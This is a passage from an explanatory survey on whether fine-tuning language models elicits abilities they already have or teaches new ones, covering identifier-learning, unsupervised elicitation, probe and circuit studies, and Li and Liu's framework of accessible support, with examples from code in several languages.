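| | Right at least once in 50 tries | Never right in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of passes before the model knew it | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Known after 20 passes | 98.4% | 69.7% |

Facts that the model had got right in at least a tenth of the tries before training took only one pass on average to learn. But by the study's totals, only about 8% of the identifiers were latent. Roughly nine tenths of the identifiers the model got right at the end were ones it had never produced in 50 tries before training. Some of these may have been weakly present, because 50 tries can easily miss a rare success. Even so, this run is hard to describe as mainly a change of style.

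In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 400 identifiers from another catalogue, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on terms they had held back. Of the held-back terms the model got wrong before training, it ever got only 5.8% right afterward. An arbitrary identifier can't be worked out from other identifiers. Library function names are also somewhat arbitrary, though they usually hint at what the function does. A rule of syntax applies to every program that uses it. A model learning Gleam has to learn both the names and the syntax, and a count based on the names alone would make the language look harder to learn than it is.

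### Training without outside answers

Another approach is to take away the outside answers and see how much of the gain remains. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a pretrained model a set of questions with proposed answers and had it label each answer true or false. They then fine-tuned it on its own labels. To choose the labels, their software searches for a set with a high score:

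U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the sum and I(D). Without I(D), labeling everything true could score well. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one label at a time.

Llama 3 models trained this way did as well as models trained on correct labels at checking solutions to school mathematics problems and recognising common misconceptions. As in Apple's self-distillation, the models must have judged the answers using what they had learned in earlier training. The rules about contradictions added a little outside information, but they were simple, such as the rule that two different answers to one question can't both be true.

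A control experiment shows what the method can't do. The researchers created pairs of poems and counted whichever one contained the word "sun" as better. The model had no way to know this preference, and its own labels led to results no better than guessing.

A follow-up, *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that with about 2,000 examples, a simpler method recovered 91 to 99% of the improvement that correct labels brought. With about 30,000, the models trained on correct labels gained more from the extra data than those trained on their own labels. One explanation is that the first examples mostly elicit and later ones increasingly teach, which would make both *LIMA* and Raghavendra and colleagues partly right. Another is that errors in the model's own labels may do more harm as the training set grows.

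The method doesn't transfer directly to code. One of its central rules is that different answers to the same problem contradict each other, which holds for sums but not for programs, since two different programs can both be correct. When Wen and colleagues used their method to train a version of the assistant Claude, it scored about the same on average as a version trained with human labels, but lower on mathematics and coding.

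### Abilities beneath a thin layer

All these tests rely on a model's output or its loss. Other researchers have examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used small models and artificial tasks, so that the researchers knew exactly what pretraining had taught. In one experiment, they pretrained models on simple stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The loss on stories with twists rose, so judging by their behaviour, the models had lost the ability to write them.

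The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to detect from the activations whether a story contains a twist. They compared the results with those from two control models, one pretrained with such stories and one without. At a low learning rate, none of the three fine-tuning recipes removed a meaningful amount of this information. At a higher rate, the models kept somewhat less of it.

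A few steps of retraining on stories with twists restored the ability. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay nearly unchanged. Zheng and colleagues' experiment on spurious forgetting, which used invented biographies, suggests the same.

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model can use it to write anything. Retraining tests this better, if there is a control. To test whether StarCoder still knew Ruby, one could train it briefly on a few Ruby programs and measure how quickly its score recovered. A fast recovery would be stronger evidence if a similar model that had never trained on Ruby learned much more slowly from the same programs. Pretraining such a model would take a lot of compute, but a smaller pair of models might be enough. The number of bits StarCoder absorbed during retraining would then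 measure how much Ruby it had really lost.

The story experiment covers only suppressing an ability, not improving one. Prakash and colleagues studied an improvement in 2024. They tested Llama 7B and several fine-tuned versions of it on keeping track of which object is in which box. Versions fine-tuned on arithmetic had become much better at the task, although it involves no arithmetic.

To find out why, Prakash and colleagues identified the circuit for the task, the small set of connected components inside the model that produces the answer. The fine-tuned models used mainly the same circuit as the original, which still worked in roughly the same way, by following the position of the right object in the text. The gain came mostly from components that handled this position information better. Fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism from pretraining, much as web-page exercises improved CodeM's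 Java.

*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) offers broader but less detailed evidence. It compared fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 models and located the internal channels most closely tied to mathematics or science in a given human language. The sets of channels overlapped far more than chance would explain, even between models fine-tuned in different ways. This fits the idea that fine-tuning uses existing structure, but the same channels could also carry new knowledge.

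Tracing is harder for code, mainly because the answers are longer. In the box task the model only names an object, and researchers can trace which components lead to that word. A program may have hundreds of tokens, and writing it involves syntax, library names and a choice of algorithm. It is more realistic to trace a single decision, such as whether a model writing R starts counting at 0 or 1.

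### Which programs a model can reach

Li and Liu argue that the training method alone doesn't show whether training elicited an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The supervised loss is the same whether the answers come from a person, a stronger model, a long search or the model's own successful attempts. They therefore question a two-way split that links supervised fine-tuning with elicitation and reinforcement learning with new abilities, based on their reputations for imitation and discovery.

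They compare how likely an answer is in the training data with how likely the starting model was to give it:

p_demo(y|x) / p₀(y|x)

If half the training answers to a problem use a method that the starting model chose 5% of the time, the ratio of the two rates is 10, and training only has to shift the model's preferences. If the training answers instead contain a library name of five tokens, each with a probability of 1% under the starting model, the model would produce that name with a probability of one in ten billion. The ratio is then enormous, and training has to do more than shift preferences.

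A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so in principle it could produce any text. Li and Liu therefore consider accessible support, meaning what a model can produce within a limited budget, and distinguish four situations. The last column gives a code example of each.

| Position of the desired behaviour | What training has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the model's output | Make it consistent | Giving one complete function in reply to a request |
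| Rare, but appears with enough attempts | Select the successes and make them frequent | An OCaml test for prime string lengths, right in 2 of 200 attempts |
| Behind a series of unlikely steps | Change how the model searches, or reward partial progress | DELTA's robot factories, with partial credit as a warm-up |
| Out of reach | Supply new information | A Gleam library function missing from pretraining |

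In the second situation, training can produce large gains without adding any new ability. Under the formula for ideal reinforcement learning, a 2% success rate rises to 13% with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 0.5), and to 75% with a weaker one (β = 0.2).

Many comparisons between training methods are unfair. If reinforcement learning can use tests to pick out rare successes while supervised training gets only a fixed set of ordinary answers, the tests may explain the difference in results. Li and Liu suggest comparing reinforcement learning with supervised training on answers that pass the same tests. MultiPL-T did this kind of supervised training, except for programs that the model could write only with the help of the Python solution.

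Li and Liu propose a way of classifying cases, but they run no experiments and give no formula for the boundaries between categories. For code, the boundary depends on the number of attempts, the prompt and the tools. GPT-5.4 rose from 0% to 100% in Whitespace because it worked as an agent, not because of training. A study claiming that training has made a program newly reachable therefore has to state what the starting model was allowed to try, and give the model the same attempts and tools before and after training.
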